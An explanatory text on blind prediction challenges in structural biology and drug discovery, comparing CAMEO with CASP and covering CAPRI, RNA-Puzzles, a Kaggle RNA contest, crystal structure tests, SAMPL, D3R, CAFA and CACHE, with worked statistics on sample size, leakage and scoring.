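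A single round has too few targets to measure calibration precisely. Suppose a program assigns 90% confidence to each of 40 structures. If that confidence is accurate, about 36 should be correct, but anything from 32 to 39 would be unsurprising. A program that was right only 80% of the time would average 32 and could easily reach 35. CASP16 had eight targets with antibodies or nanobodies, so it could have exposed gross overconfidence on them but not moderate overconfidence. Five models for each target, or hundreds of residues in each model, help less than it might seem, because errors within one target tend to occur together.

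## Should blind tests run every week or every two years?

A CASP round has too few targets to separate methods of similar quality or to expose moderate overconfidence, and developers must wait two years for the next one. CAMEO (Continuous Automated Model EvaluatiOn), which Torsten Schwede's group in Basel runs, has tested automatic servers blind every week since 2012. A weekly test is better for comparing such servers on the kinds of structure laboratories usually produce, while CASP is better for unusual problems, where people have to look for suitable targets and decide what counts as a good answer.

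### How CAMEO works

CAMEO depends on a quirk of the PDB's schedule. The archive publishes the sequences of its coming entries at 03:00 UTC on Saturday, but does not release the structures until 00:00 UTC on Wednesday. CAMEO's *General Workflow* describes what happens in the 93 hours between and just afterwards:

1. CAMEO downloads the sequences and removes entries with unknown residues or with modified ones that it can't convert to standard residues.
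2. It groups near-duplicates and keeps one entry from each group. Two proteins count as duplicates if their sequences are at least 99% identical.
3. It searches the PDB for templates. A target is easy if one known structure closely matches all its chains, which for proteins means at least 85% identical residues over at least 70% of the sequence. It is medium if the match is more distant, and hard if no known structure covers every chain.
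4. It discards the easy targets, except those with a ligand that is missing from the matching structures.
5. It sends the remaining targets to the servers, which return up to five models by email. Only the first model counts in the summary tables.
6. Once the structures are out, it scores the models automatically. It leaves out low-resolution cryo-EM structures, assemblies of more than 200 chains and, since July 2025, NMR structures.

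*Beyond Single Chains* (Robin, Škrinjar and colleagues, 2025) covers 76 weeks from January 2024 to June 2025. Of the 23,629 new PDB entries in that period, 12,205 became targets, or about 160 a week. These included 3,266 hard targets, 2,106 medium ones and 6,833 easy ones with a new ligand.

A hard target in CAMEO may consist entirely of familiar proteins. One example is a dengue virus protein bound to part of a mouse antibody. Both had relatives in the PDB, but no known structure showed such a pair together.

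CAMEO now has one category, for complete complexes. It closed its category for single protein chains in April 2025, after 692 weeks and 11,349 targets. It has also discontinued its tests of predicted contacts, ligand binding sites and estimates of model quality.

CAMEO's main measures are lDDT for the whole complex, a version of lDDT for the interfaces between chains, and two scores for ligands. It favors scores that don't require superposition, because nobody divides flexible proteins into evaluation units. It doesn't publish an overall ranking.

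The Saturday release doesn't include the number of copies of each chain, so servers have to work it out. Missing chains lower a server's score but extra chains don't, so a server could hedge by putting several arrangements into one model. Zhang and colleagues found this loophole in CASP16. CAMEO's downloadable data include the QS-score, which compares the structures in both directions and could expose such hedging.

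### Earlier automatic tests

CAFASP, which began in the late 1990s, tested automatic servers on CASP's targets, so its samples were just as small. It lost importance once CASP began evaluating servers itself. Karplus, in *Assessment of SAM-T04 predictions for CASP6*, notes that by 2004 only a few servers entered CAFASP but not CASP.

LiveBench and EVA used the PDB's new structures to get larger samples. *LiveBench-1* tested six servers on proteins released between October 1999 and April 2000. EVA began in June 2000. It sent new sequences to servers and published the results every week (Eyrich, Martí-Renom and colleagues, 2001, *EVA*). At first, both projects used structures that were already public, so a server that updated its template library quickly could have contained the answer. By 2001, EVA had started to download sequences before the PDB released the structures, as CAMEO does.

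EVA's developers objected that CASP's assessors had only one or two months to judge about 10,000 predictions, and that some of the assessors' conclusions rested on too few proteins to be statistically significant. With a larger sample, researchers can detect smaller changes. In a later paper, also called *EVA*, Rost and Eyrich used more than 20,000 predictions to show that better searches and larger sequence databases had raised the accuracy of secondary structure prediction by more than 4%.

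### How much do 1,000 targets help?

The standard error of an average score measures how far it is likely to be from the average over a very large number of similar targets. For n independent targets whose scores have a standard deviation s, it is

standard error = s / √n.

If the standard deviation of scores across targets is 20 points, the standard error of the average is 20/√50 = 2.8 points with 50 targets and 20/√1,000 = 0.6 points with 1,000. The 95% range around the average shrinks from about ±5.5 points to ±1.2, so twenty times as many targets make the average about 4.5 times as precise.

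The gain is smaller if the targets are related. Suppose the 1,000 targets come from 100 families of ten, and scores within a family have a correlation of 0.5. They are then worth only

1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 182

independent targets, and the standard error is 1.5 points. Such families are common in the PDB. Robin, Haas and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Automated Model EvaluatiOn (CAMEO)*, found 4,755 possible ligand targets among the structures released in 2020, and at least 219 of them contained the main protease of the coronavirus that causes COVID-19. CAMEO removes duplicates within a week, but the same protein can return the next week with a different ligand.

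Easy targets also add little to a comparison, because most methods do well on them. Eyrich and colleagues found that 85% of the new chains in EVA's first year resembled known structures. CAMEO filters out the closest matches, but a more sensitive search still found related structures for 1,734 of the 2,028 targets from 2020 that passed the filter and consisted of a single kind of protein.

Suppose a large test has 850 easy targets and 150 difficult ones. If two methods tie on the easy targets and one leads by 5 points on the difficult ones, its overall lead is only 0.75 points. On the difficult targets alone, the standard error of each method's average is 1.6 points. A small competition with 50 targets chosen for their difficulty would have a standard error of 2.8 points, so the large test is less than twice as precise on difficult targets.

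Missing predictions also complicate the comparison. One baseline in the old single-chain category apparently just looked up each target in the AlphaFold Database. In one CAMEO results table, it returned 65 models for 141 targets. Its average lDDT was 83.1 on the targets it modelled, but 38.3 if missing models counted as zero. Baker (2012) advised readers of a web forum to use the average over all targets, because some servers modelled only the easy ones.

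CAMEO's current site instead compares servers on the targets they have all predicted. This is fairer to servers that did not receive every target, but it shrinks the sample. When Robin and colleagues compared AlphaFold 3 with three other servers in 2025, only 516 of 3,402 protein complexes remained. Complexes of identical chains made up 39% of the full set but 53% of these 516. Haas (2018) pointed out in *Continuous Benchmarking of Protein Structure Predictions* that hard targets tend to drop out, which puts the best server at a disadvantage because its model of a difficult protein doesn't count if no other server returned one.

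### Do CAMEO and CASP give different results?

There seems to be no well-documented case of CAMEO and CASP ranking the same versions of the same methods differently. Such a case would be hard to find, since CAMEO publishes no overall ranking and developers change their servers between CASP rounds. The closest example involves EVA, a forerunner of CAMEO. *CAFASP3 in the Spotlight of EVA* (Eyrich, Przybylski and colleagues, 2003) compared EVA's results with those from the 2002 round of CASP and found that the round's targets without close relatives were not fully representative, and that careless ranking could mislead.

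AlphaFold 3's results for ligands show that a program can come first in two tests but be less accurate in one of them. It beat the competitors in CASP16 and the three conventional docking baselines in CAMEO. Its median error on CASP16's ligands was just over 1 Å, so more than half of its predictions would have met CAMEO's standard of 2 Å. In CAMEO, only about 40% of its predictions for drug-like ligands met that standard.

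The choice of targets probably explains much of the difference. CASP16's ligand set was relatively easy, while CAMEO takes whatever laboratories deposit. Robin and colleagues found that AlphaFold 3 again did worse on complexes unlike its training data. Some of these predictions were not blind, because the period began in January 2024, before AlphaFold 3 was available, and the researchers must have run it on the earliest targets after the structures were public. It could not have learned those structures in training, though, because its training data ended in 2021.

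The information that servers receive can also affect their ranking. For complexes of identical chains, the servers MultiFOLD and MultiFOLD2 scored higher in CAMEO than AlphaFold 3, largely because they predict the number of copies, while CAMEO runs AlphaFold 3 with one copy of each chain. If the real complex is a pair, even a perfect model of one chain gets an lDDT of no more than about 0.5. On antibody complexes, most of which had one copy of each chain, AlphaFold 3 tied with MultiFOLD2 at a median lDDT of 0.81. A biologist who already knows the number of copies would learn more from CAMEO's alternative scores, which don't penalise missing chains, or from the stage of CASP16 in which the organisers supplied the number.

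### What a weekly test gives up

CAMEO's *FAQ* and CASP's recent practice show how differently the two tests work:

| | CAMEO | CASP |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | About 160 a week | About 100 every two years |
| Entrants | Servers only | Servers and human groups |
| Time to predict | Less than four days | Three days for servers, usually two or three weeks for human groups |
| Results | Soon after the PDB releases the structures | About three months after predictions close |
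| Judging | Automatic scores | Automatic scores and independent assessors |

A test for servers alone would have missed AlphaFold2 in 2020, when it competed as a human group. CAMEO saves money on assessors and on recruiting laboratories, but each participant needs enough computing power to run a server all year on a steady flow of targets. Robin and colleagues acknowledge that many developers of deep learning methods can't afford this. Their comparison of protein complexes included three participating servers, whereas CASP16's assessors ranked 87 groups.

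CAMEO is considering running developers' programs itself instead of relying on their servers. It could then give every program the same computing resources, which CASP does not do. But CAMEO would have to pay for the computing, and companies that keep their programs secret would probably not take part.

Without assessors, nobody examines a reference structure that looks wrong. CAMEO can use fixed rules to reject poor data, but such rules would probably have accepted the faulty NMR structure in CASP14, which had passed the usual quality checks. CAMEO no longer uses NMR structures, but X-ray and cryo-EM structures can also contain errors. A few such errors will hardly affect an average over thousands of targets unless they consistently favour one method.

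CAMEO also can't ask laboratories to keep their results secret until the PDB releases them. But automatic servers are unlikely to use a picture in a paper, and developers could hardly adjust 160 predictions a week by hand. One leak would affect CAMEO's results much less than those of CASP16's antibody category, which had only eight targets.

Schwede's group runs CAMEO and also develops SWISS-MODEL, one of the competing servers. Automatic scoring and public data make it hard for the group to favour SWISS-MODEL when judging a particular prediction, but the group still chooses the filters and measures.

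### Can developers tune their methods to the weekly targets?

CAMEO gives developers quick feedback. *Continuous Automated Model EvaluatiOn (CAMEO) complementing the critical assessment of structure prediction* (Haas, Barbato and colleagues, 2017) reports that CAMEO sends developers a weekly email with warnings about poor performance, and that many CASP participants have used CAMEO to prepare. Developers can also run an old version of a server alongside the new one and compare them on the same targets. *IntFOLD* describes a comparison of successive versions this way.

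Weekly tests also let new methods be tested blind without waiting for CASP. *Accurate De Novo Prediction of Protein Contact Map by Ultra-Deep Learning Model* describes a server that entered weekly testing in September 2016, well over a year before the next CASP round, and had results for 41 hard targets within two months.

The feedback can also help locate a problem. On one target that Haas presented, the best server scored an lDDT of 32, while a model built from the best available template scored 47. Haas's group had used the answer to find that template, so the comparison was unfair to the servers, but it showed that they had missed useful information in the PDB.

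CAMEO lets developers register unfinished methods anonymously, and only other developers see the results. In 2020 there were 25 of these development servers and 15 public ones. This privacy makes it easier to test a risky idea, but also to select a lucky result. If a laboratory enters 20 equally good versions and receives 80 targets, the highest-scoring version will appear about 2 points better than it is, assuming independent scores with a standard deviation of 10 points. The laboratory should therefore use one period to choose a version and a later one to report its accuracy. Developers can publish results from a development server only if they make its complete dataset public. This rule stops them from leaving out bad weeks, but it doesn't appear to require them to reveal the other 19 versions.

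Robin and colleagues warn that fixed test sets such as PoseBusters quickly end up in developers' training data. CAMEO's old targets can end up there too, but its weekly schedule protects new tests because the next week's structures are still hidden.

Developers can nevertheless tune a method to the usual mix of targets. Suppose a change adds 5 points on the 5% of targets that are most unusual and costs half a point on the rest. The average falls by

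0.95 × 0.5 − 0.05 × 5 ≈ 0.2 points,

so a developer who looks only at the average would reject the change. This is reasonable if most users work on ordinary proteins, but bad for those who study unusual ones. Reporting hard targets separately helps only if there are enough of each unusual kind. CASP is a useful check here, because its organisers look for difficult targets and its assessors can add measures that developers have not been optimising for months.

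## How do other fields run blind tests against hidden measurements?

Like CASP, blind tests of docking, RNA, crystals and drug binding keep a measurement hidden until the predictions are in. They differ in what entrants submit and in how much of the answer entrants receive along the way.

CAPRI tests protein docking, the prediction of how proteins fit together. RNA-Puzzles tests predictions of RNA structure, and a 2025 contest on Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions, did the same. The Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre (CCDC) runs blind tests of predicted crystal structures for small molecules. SAMPL (Statistical Assessment of the Modeling of Proteins and Ligands) and D3R (the Drug Design Data Resource) tested calculations used in drug design.

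| Test | Who holds the answer | What entrants submit | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPRI | Laboratories and assessors | Structures of a complex, or a choice among other groups' structures | Contacts and distances where the proteins meet |
| RNA-Puzzles | Laboratories and organisers | Up to five structures | Distance errors and base pairs |
| Kaggle RNA contest | Laboratories and organisers | A program | Overall shape, best of five structures |
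| Crystal structure blind tests | Laboratories and the CCDC | A list of possible crystals | Whether the real crystal is on the list, and its rank |
| SAMPL | Data providers and organisers | Mostly energies | Error against experiment |
| D3R | Data providers and organisers | Ligand positions and rankings by affinity | RMSD and rank correlation |

### Finding a good answer and recognising it

A docking program generates many possible arrangements of two proteins and then chooses among them. If its final answer is wrong, either step may have failed. CAPRI separates the steps with a scoring round. Predictors submit their own best models and can also upload a larger set, typically of up to 100. The organisers pool these sets, remove the names and give the pool to scorers, who pick the models they consider best. A scorer's method is at fault if it misses a good model in the pool, but not if the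 pool contains none. CASP16 set a similar task with the MassiveFold models, but those all came from AlphaFold2, whereas CAPRI's pool comes from many programs.

A high-quality model in CAPRI must reproduce at least half of the real contacts between the proteins and come within 1 Å of the reference on one of two distance measures. An acceptable model needs only a tenth of the contacts and can be off by up to 4 Å at the interface. In the 2022 joint round with CASP, groups produced high-quality models for about 40% of the 37 targets, up from 8% two years earlier. CAPRI's assessors attributed the improvement to AlphaFold2 and AlphaFold-Multimer.

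Crystal structure prediction also involves generating candidates and then choosing among them. The molecules of a drug can pack into a crystal in many ways, and the packing can affect how well the drug dissolves. *The seventh blind test of crystal structure prediction* (Hunnisett, Nyman and colleagues, 2024) describes how the rules have changed since the first test in 1999. At first, groups could submit only three structures per molecule, so a group might have generated the right one but left it out.

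The choice is difficult because the energy differences are tiny. Hunnisett, Francia and colleagues (2024), in a companion paper with the same title, report that two crystal forms of a molecule typically differ in energy by 1 to 2 kJ/mol, while widely used quantum-mechanical calculations have errors of about 3 kJ/mol. Even so, in the fourth test, Marcus Neumann and two colleagues ranked the real crystal first for all four targets. In a later retrospective test, their method ranked the real crystal first for eight of ten structures from earlier rounds.

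The seventh test, which ran from 2020 to 2022, had separate phases for search and ranking. In the first, groups submitted lists of up to 1,500 structures per target, and the organisers checked whether the real crystal was among them. In the second, 22 groups ranked the same sets of 100 or 500 structures, which included close matches to the known crystals. Because these structures came from the first phase, the organisers altered each one slightly and standardised the files so that groups wouldn't recognise their own work. They left out one variant of a known crystal because they would have had to build it by hand, which might have given it away.

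Giving credit for a correct answer anywhere on a long list tests whether the search was thorough, but a chemist can't investigate 1,500 candidates. Requiring a high rank is closer to what the chemist needs, though how much a high rank means depends on the length of the list. In a random order, a particular structure has a 10% chance of landing in the top ten of a set of 100, but only a 2% chance in a set of 500.

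Long lists also let organisers compare the searches. After the third test, Bouke van Eijck found that most of the structures one method generated for two of the molecules did not appear on other groups' lists. The searches were therefore missing many plausible crystals, which a count of correct answers would not have shown.

In the ranking phase, the main quantum-mechanical methods all predicted that both known forms of a flexible drug candidate were more than 4 kJ/mol less stable than the best structure in the set. Either the methods share an error or a more stable form exists that nobody has yet observed, and the known crystals are not enough to tell which.

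The reference structure for another target, a molecule containing silicon and iodine, changed after the deadline. The laboratory found that its crystal also contained a substantial amount of bromine left over from the synthesis. It made pure material and measured the structure again. The overall geometry had hardly changed, so the assessment remained valid.

### Submitting a program instead of a prediction

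RNA-Puzzles has run blind tests since 2010. Participants promise on its website to use the sequences only for prediction and not to share them outside their working group. The organisers don't reveal which laboratory is solving the structure. RNA-Puzzles has been small for most of its history. *New prediction categories in CASP15* counts 22 evaluated challenges from 2010 to 2021, with around ten regular participants. *RNA-Puzzles Round V* (2024) covers 23 structures and 18 groups.

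RMSD alone can hide important mistakes in an RNA structure, so the assessors also check its base pairs and other contacts. Interaction network fidelity, or INF, is

INF = √(P × R)

where P is the share of predicted contacts that are real and R the share of real contacts that the model includes. If a model has 16 contacts, 12 of them correct, and the real structure has 20, then P is 0.75, R is 0.60 and INF is 0.67. Dividing the RMSD by INF gives the deformation index, which penalises a model that has roughly the right shape but the wrong contacts.

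RNA-Puzzles gives servers 48 hours for each puzzle and experts three to four weeks. In *RNA-Puzzles in the AI era*, Miao and Westhof (2026) object that a single scoreboard mixes predictions made with different levels of effort. They want separate classes for human, automatic, hybrid and assisted predictions, and checks for leakage before and after each test.

The Kaggle contest avoided the mixture by accepting only programs. Lee, He and colleagues (2025), in *Template-based RNA structure prediction advanced through a blind code competition*, describe how it worked:

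1. For three months, more than 1,700 teams could submit up to two programs a day. Kaggle ran them on its own servers, without internet access, on sequences that the teams never saw.
2. Each program returned five structures per target, and the best one counted. To make entry easier, programs had to place only one atom per nucleotide.
3. A public leaderboard showed the teams' average scores beside those of AlphaFold 3 and Vfold, the expert group that had led the RNA category in CASP16.
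4. Each team chose two programs as its final entries. After the deadline, the organisers ran them on 20 targets whose structures had not been public during the contest.

The score ran from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.45 indicated the correct overall fold. The top three teams were far ahead of Vfold on the public leaderboard, but not on the ten final targets that Vfold had also predicted:

| Entrant | Public leaderboard, 8 targets | Final test, 10 targets |
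|---|---|---|
| john | 0.671 | 0.491 |
| odat | 0.653 | 0.418 |
| Eigen | 0.615 | 0.425 |
| Vfold | 0.461 | 0.507 |

On the public leaderboard, the teams had the advantage of being able to adjust their programs in response to the scores. For targets from CASP16, they were also working almost a year later than Vfold, with more related structures to learn from. The final targets were different too, so the table can't show how much of the lead came from either advantage. With only ten targets in the final test, most differences between these four entrants were not statistically significant. The contest therefore showed that automatic programs could come close to a leading expert group, but not that they had overtaken it.

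On one large RNA, the programs did much better than the experts. Vfold scored 0.373 because its library did not yet contain a recently published relative of the target, while several programs found the relative automatically and scored above 0.8. The two best teams relied heavily on such relatives as templates, an approach little used in most recent deep learning methods for RNA. But 19 of the 20 final targets had a possible template, compared with 3 of 12 in CASP15, so the result may not hold for RNAs without one. CASP cited the contest when it asked laboratories for RNA and DNA targets without known relatives for its 2026 round.

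If competitors submit code, they cannot correct its answers by hand or look up targets whose sequences they have never seen. Organisers can also save the code and run it on structures that laboratories solve later. *Ribonanza* reports that in an earlier Kaggle contest, on the chemical reactivity of RNA, the organisers reserved a million sequences for the final evaluation but had data for only 20,000 of them when the contest opened.

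A code contest's main disadvantage is that it excludes methods that need human judgement, internet access or more computing power than the organisers provide. It also equalises computing power only for running the programs, not for training them. Much of Eigen's improvement came from training on a machine with unusually large memory.

A hidden test set also stops being blind once researchers use its scores for development. After the contest, one participant combined several leading programs using an automated search guided by scores on the final targets. The combination averaged 0.635 over all 20 targets, compared with 0.577 for the winning program. Lee and colleagues built another program, RNAPro, from the teams' best ideas, and it reached 0.640. They acknowledge that RNAPro still needs a new blind test.

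### Supplying part of the answer to locate the error

A prediction of how tightly a drug binds can fail because the program puts the drug in the wrong position, or because it misjudges the binding strength even when the position is right. SAMPL addressed this partly by testing simpler problems without a protein, such as predicting the hydration free energy, which is the change in free energy when a molecule moves from a gas into water.

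In the fourth SAMPL challenge, entrants predicted this energy for 47 small molecules. Several of the best methods had typical errors of about 1.2 kcal/mol, on values that spanned nearly 20 kcal/mol. These methods could easily separate molecules that strongly prefer water from those that don't. But at room temperature, an error of that size changes the predicted ratio of concentrations in water and gas by a factor of about 7.6.

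D3R used proteins and drug-like molecules. It ran three of its Grand Challenges between 2016 and 2019, with 28 to 51 laboratories in each. Both series were dormant by 2024, when CASP16 took up the problem using unpublished data from the drug companies Roche and Idorsia. As in D3R, entrants predicted the position of each molecule on its protein and ranked the molecules by how tightly they bound.

The assessors compared these rankings with experiment using Kendall's τ, which considers every pair of ligands:

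τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs.

Suppose the true order is A, B, C, D and a program predicts A, C, B, D. Five of the six pairs are in the right order and one is wrong, so τ is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Random orders average 0, and a complete reversal gives −1.

The best entrant put about 71% of pairs in the right order (τ = 0.42). The main analysis by Gilson and colleagues gives a maximum τ of 0.39. It leaves out 18 affinities that were already public, 17 of them in Roche's own patents.

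The noise ceiling was below 1 because the measured affinities can be wrong by a factor of about three. The assessors estimated the ceiling by adding random errors of this size to the data 1,000 times and comparing each altered ranking with the original. The average τ was 0.76 for the enzyme autotaxin but 0.54 for another enzyme, chymase. Chymase's ligands covered a much narrower range of affinities, so small errors changed their order more often. This means a good method can get a mediocre score on a test set with a narrow range of answers. The combined ceiling was 0.73, well above the best prediction.

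In the second stage, entrants had the experimental structures, which removed the error from misplaced ligands but left the error in converting a structure into an affinity. The rankings did not improve, and most of the D3R challenges had the same outcome.

Gilson and colleagues conclude that the main weakness is probably in the formulas and models that estimate affinity. This applies only to the methods that took part. No group used simulations that calculate binding energies from the movements of the atoms, which had done particularly well in the last D3R challenge and may benefit more from a correct starting structure. The groups and ligands also changed somewhat between stages, which could have hidden a small improvement.

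### Controls that the organisers run

Organisers can run simple or readily available methods themselves to check whether the winner did better than these, since a ranking of entrants does not show this. For the CASP16 affinities, the assessors ranked the ligands by molecular weight, assuming that heavier molecules bind more tightly. This rule did almost as well as the best entrant, which shows that the more elaborate methods had added little. The rule is not dependable, however, since it did poorly on one of the D3R proteins.

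For ligand positions, the most important control was AlphaFold 3. Its overall lead over the best entrant, ClusPro (0.80 to 0.69), hides some variation between proteins:

| Protein | Ligands | AlphaFold 3 | ClusPro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autotaxin | 189 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Chymase | 17 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Cathepsin G | 2 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Coronavirus main protease | 20 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

AlphaFold 3 lost on the coronavirus enzyme partly because the assessors' runs produced no answer for four ligands that form a chemical bond with it, and each of these counted as zero. Without them, AlphaFold 3's average score would have been about 0.79.

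The most surprising result came from WDR55, a human protein that had no known binding site and no similar complex in the PDB. Entrants did badly on it on average, but AlphaFold 3 placed the ligand within 0.48 Å of its measured position. This is an exception to the weakness on unfamiliar complexes that Škrinjar and colleagues found, but one success can't overturn a pattern measured across 2,600 complexes.

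A control's result also depends on how the organisers run it. The assessors ran a conventional docking program, AutoDock Vina, with standard settings and acknowledged that tuning would probably have improved its average of 0.38. Beating a control with standard settings is therefore weaker evidence than beating an expert who uses the same program. The Kaggle contest included both kinds of comparison, with AlphaFold 3 as the control and Vfold's predictions as the expert entry.

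Allowing several attempts made little difference in the ligand test. When the assessors counted each group's best model instead of its first, the average over all groups rose only from 0.30 to 0.37. AlphaFold 3 also beat the groups' best models.

### One-time challenges beside permanent benchmarks

Researchers who simulate matter atom by atom have begun to call for similar tests. They train machine-learning models on quantum-mechanical calculations to predict the energies of atoms and the forces on them. *A strategic roadmap for an atomistic machine-learning ecosystem* (Behler, Ceriotti and colleagues, 2026) credits public benchmarks with making such models more accurate and easier to compare. But it warns that developers start to optimise for a benchmark once careers and funding depend on it. A benchmark's test structures also tend to end up in the training data of later models, usually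 by accident.

They therefore recommend one-time challenges modelled on CASP and the crystal structure tests. The answers to a new challenge can't be in the training data, although similar structures can be. Experiments can also provide answers that are impractical to calculate, such as the rate of a reaction.

A measurement can also expose errors that a model has learned from its training data. Suppose a quantum-mechanical method has an error of 50 units, and a machine learning model reproduces the method's results with an independent error of 5. The model's total error against experiment is √(50² + 5²), or about 50.2. If a benchmark scored the model against the calculations, eliminating the error of 5 would improve its score but hardly improve its agreement with experiment.

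However, a disagreement with experiment does not show what caused the error. According to Behler and colleagues, it may come from the predicted forces, the way the simulation moves the atoms, or a simulation that was too short. A challenge in this field would therefore also benefit from stages that supply part of the answer. Benchmarks remain useful for frequent, inexpensive tests of individual components, and the roadmap recommends using challenges alongside them.

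Challenges are expensive, particularly if they require new experiments, and the end of D3R shows that they can be hard to sustain. The roadmap suggests that the winner of each challenge organise the next one without competing in it. This would share the work and prevent organisers from judging their own entries, but it would also keep the most successful group out of the next test. The winning program could still be included as a control, but someone other than the organisers should run it, since it is their own method.

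## What if the answer is incomplete or has yet to be measured?

A CASP target has one reference structure, and assessors can score a prediction against all of it. Many scientific questions have no such answer. Biologists keep adding to the list of a protein's known functions, and nobody knows which compounds bind to a protein until a laboratory tests them. A cell's response to a genetic change is so hard to measure and summarise that specialists disagree about how to score predictions of it. Organisers run blind tests for all these problems, but have had to change the design.

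### CAFA: waiting for biologists to find the answer

CAFA, the Critical Assessment of Functional Annotation, tests programs that predict what proteins do. It takes place about every three years, and *The field of protein function prediction as viewed by different domain scientists* reports that about 100 laboratories take part. The organisers release sequences of proteins whose functions are unknown or only partly known. According to *ProLanGO*, which describes a program that took part in the third round, groups usually have about four months to submit predictions. The organisers then wait another 6 to 12 months while curators review experimental results and add newly established functions to public databases. The organisers score the predictions against these additions.

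Predictors choose functions from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary in which general terms branch into more specific ones. For example, a protein that binds zinc also counts as binding metal ions. *An expanded evaluation of protein function prediction methods* reports that the second round compared 126 methods from 56 groups on 3,681 proteins from 18 species. The best methods did better than those of the first round, partly because they had more annotations to learn from.

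A laboratory can't leak a result it doesn't have yet, so CAFA needs less secrecy than CASP. But curators may take months to process a paper, so some of the "new" functions may have been published before the deadline. A program that searches the literature could find them.

More seriously, the list is still incomplete when the organisers score the predictions. A correct prediction counts as wrong if nobody has tested for that function. Suppose a protein has ten functions, and curators have recorded four of them by the end of the waiting period. Method A predicts eight functions, of which six are real and three are recorded. Method B predicts three, of which two are real and both of those are recorded. Precision is the share of predictions that are correct, recall is the share of functions that the method found, and F combines the two, as in CASP14's NMR assessment.

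| | Method A, as scored | Method A, in truth | Method B, as scored | Method B, in truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 3/8 = 38% | 6/8 = 75% | 2/3 = 67% | 2/3 = 67% |
| Recall | 3/4 = 75% | 6/10 = 60% | 2/4 = 50% | 2/10 = 20% |
| F | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.31 |

B wins although A is much better. If the missing functions were a random sample, every method's precision would fall by about the same proportion, and ranking them by precision would still give the same order. But biologists tend to test functions they already suspect, in proteins they care about, which favours methods that make conventional predictions.

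CAFA reduces the effect of incomplete annotations in several ways. The organisers score only proteins that gained annotations during the waiting period, so a protein that nobody studied doesn't count against anyone. They also ask for a confidence value with each prediction. *Evaluating completeness, coherence, and consistency of genome-scale function annotations* describes the two main measures. F<sub>max</sub> is the highest F that a method reaches at any confidence cutoff, so a group doesn't lose points for setting its cutoff badly. S<sub>min</sub> is the smallest "semantic distance" between the predicted and recorded functions. It gives more weight to specific terms, because predicting that a protein binds something is much easier than predicting that it binds zinc. Both measures still treat a correct prediction as wrong if it is missing from the database.

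Experiments designed for the assessment can distinguish real negatives from gaps in the records. *The CAFA challenge reports improved protein function prediction and new functional annotations* describes whole-genome screens, run in a yeast and a bacterium for CAFA's third round, to find genes involved in a few chosen functions. Biologists disable each gene in turn and test every mutant in the same way. If disabling a gene has no effect on the function, the result is a real negative, apart from experimental error. These screens are expensive and cover only the chosen functions. *LAFA* proposes the cheaper remedy of continuing to assess the same programs as annotations accumulate, so a function that biologists confirm after three years can still count in favour of a program that predicted it.

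### CACHE: testing the compounds that predictors choose

Drug-binding contests such as D3R asked about compounds that a company had already measured. CACHE, the Critical Assessment of Computational Hit-finding Experiments, lets the predictors decide what the laboratory will measure. Their task is to find hits, compounds that bind to a given protein. Herasymenko, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *CACHE Challenge #3*, describe the procedure:

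1. The organisers name a protein, and groups apply with a description of their method. Each applicant scores five other applications without knowing whose they are, and the organisers invite the top 25.
2. Each group nominates up to 100 compounds from Enamine REAL, a catalogue of billions of molecules that a supplier can make to order.
3. The supplier makes the compounds, and a laboratory tests whether they bind.
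4. Groups with at least one hit choose up to 50 similar compounds, which the laboratory also tests. If several related molecules bind, the original hit is less likely to be a fluke.
5. An independent committee, made up mainly of chemists and biophysicists from drug companies, scores the hits for quality and novelty.

The protein in the first challenge was part of LRRK2, which is linked to Parkinson's disease. CACHE notes that nobody had reported a compound that binds to the site in question. The third challenge used Mac1, part of a coronavirus protein for which chemists already knew several binders. An older contest on the enzyme Sirtuin 1 can be compared with an ordinary screen, in which researchers had already tested a large collection of compounds on the same enzyme without choosing them by computer. *A prospective compound screening contest identified broader inhibitors for Sirtuin 1*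 reports both results.

| Test | Compounds tested | Hits | Hit rate | What counted as a hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CACHE #1 (LRRK2) | 1,955 | 73 | 3.7% | Binds with a K<sub>D</sub> below 150 μM |
| CACHE #3 (Mac1) | 1,739 | 28 | 1.6% | Binding confirmed by two methods |
| Sirtuin 1 contest | 3,192 | 4 | 0.13% | Halves enzyme activity below 10 μM |
| Sirtuin 1 ordinary screen | 147,000 | 58 | 0.04% | Halves enzyme activity below 10 μM |

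K<sub>D</sub> is the concentration at which a compound occupies half of the protein's binding sites, so a lower value means tighter binding. The rates aren't comparable across proteins, because the standards differ and some proteins are much harder to bind. The two Sirtuin rows share a standard, and the contest's rate was about three times the rate in the other row. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.04), and the compound collections and laboratory conditions differed.

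All of these rates are far below those in the literature. *The Last Mile Problem* notes that published computer screens often report confirmed hit rates above 20%, but that researchers almost never publish the screens that fail. CACHE also counts the failures. *Cache* reports that the groups in its first challenge found between zero and 11 hits, with a median of two.

The definition of a hit can change the hit rate by a factor of ten. In the third challenge, 302 compounds, or 17%, gave a positive or ambiguous signal in the first experiment. The laboratory repeated the experiment on these at several concentrations and then tested 166 with a different kind of binding measurement, which confirmed 28, or 1.6% of all the compounds. It also soaked all 1,739 compounds into crystals of the protein and saw 44 of them in the binding site. Half of these had shown no clear binding in the earlier experiments,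 probably because they bind too weakly. Three turned out to be hits on retesting.

Chance plays a large part in a group's result. If every group had a true hit rate of 2% and submitted 100 compounds, about 13% of groups would find nothing, and about 5% would find five or more. With 23 groups, one would probably look outstanding by luck. One group's 11 hits in the first challenge are harder to attribute to luck. If all 23 groups had been equally good, the chance that any of them would reach 11 was about 1%. But that estimate assumes each compound's success is independent of the others, and a group that submits ten variations on one good idea can get several hits from it.

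### What about the compounds nobody nominated?

CACHE measures precision but not recall. If a group finds two binders among its 100 compounds, the catalogue might contain another 50 binders or another 50,000. Testing compounds at random would hardly help to estimate the total, because ordinary screens typically find hits at a rate of 0.01 to 0.14%, according to *Cache*. At 0.1%, the laboratory would have to test about 10,000 random compounds to find ten binders, almost six times as many as it tested in the first round of the Mac1 challenge.

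For Mac1, the organisers asked for new kinds of molecule, and more than 85% of the nominated compounds were chemically unlike the known binders. But 27 of the 28 hits shared the known binders' ring-shaped core, which mimics part of the protein's natural partner. Herasymenko and colleagues give two possible explanations: either the catalogue has no good alternatives, or the programs can't find them. One weak binder with a different core turned up in the crystals, which suggests that alternatives exist but doesn't show that any of them bind tightly.

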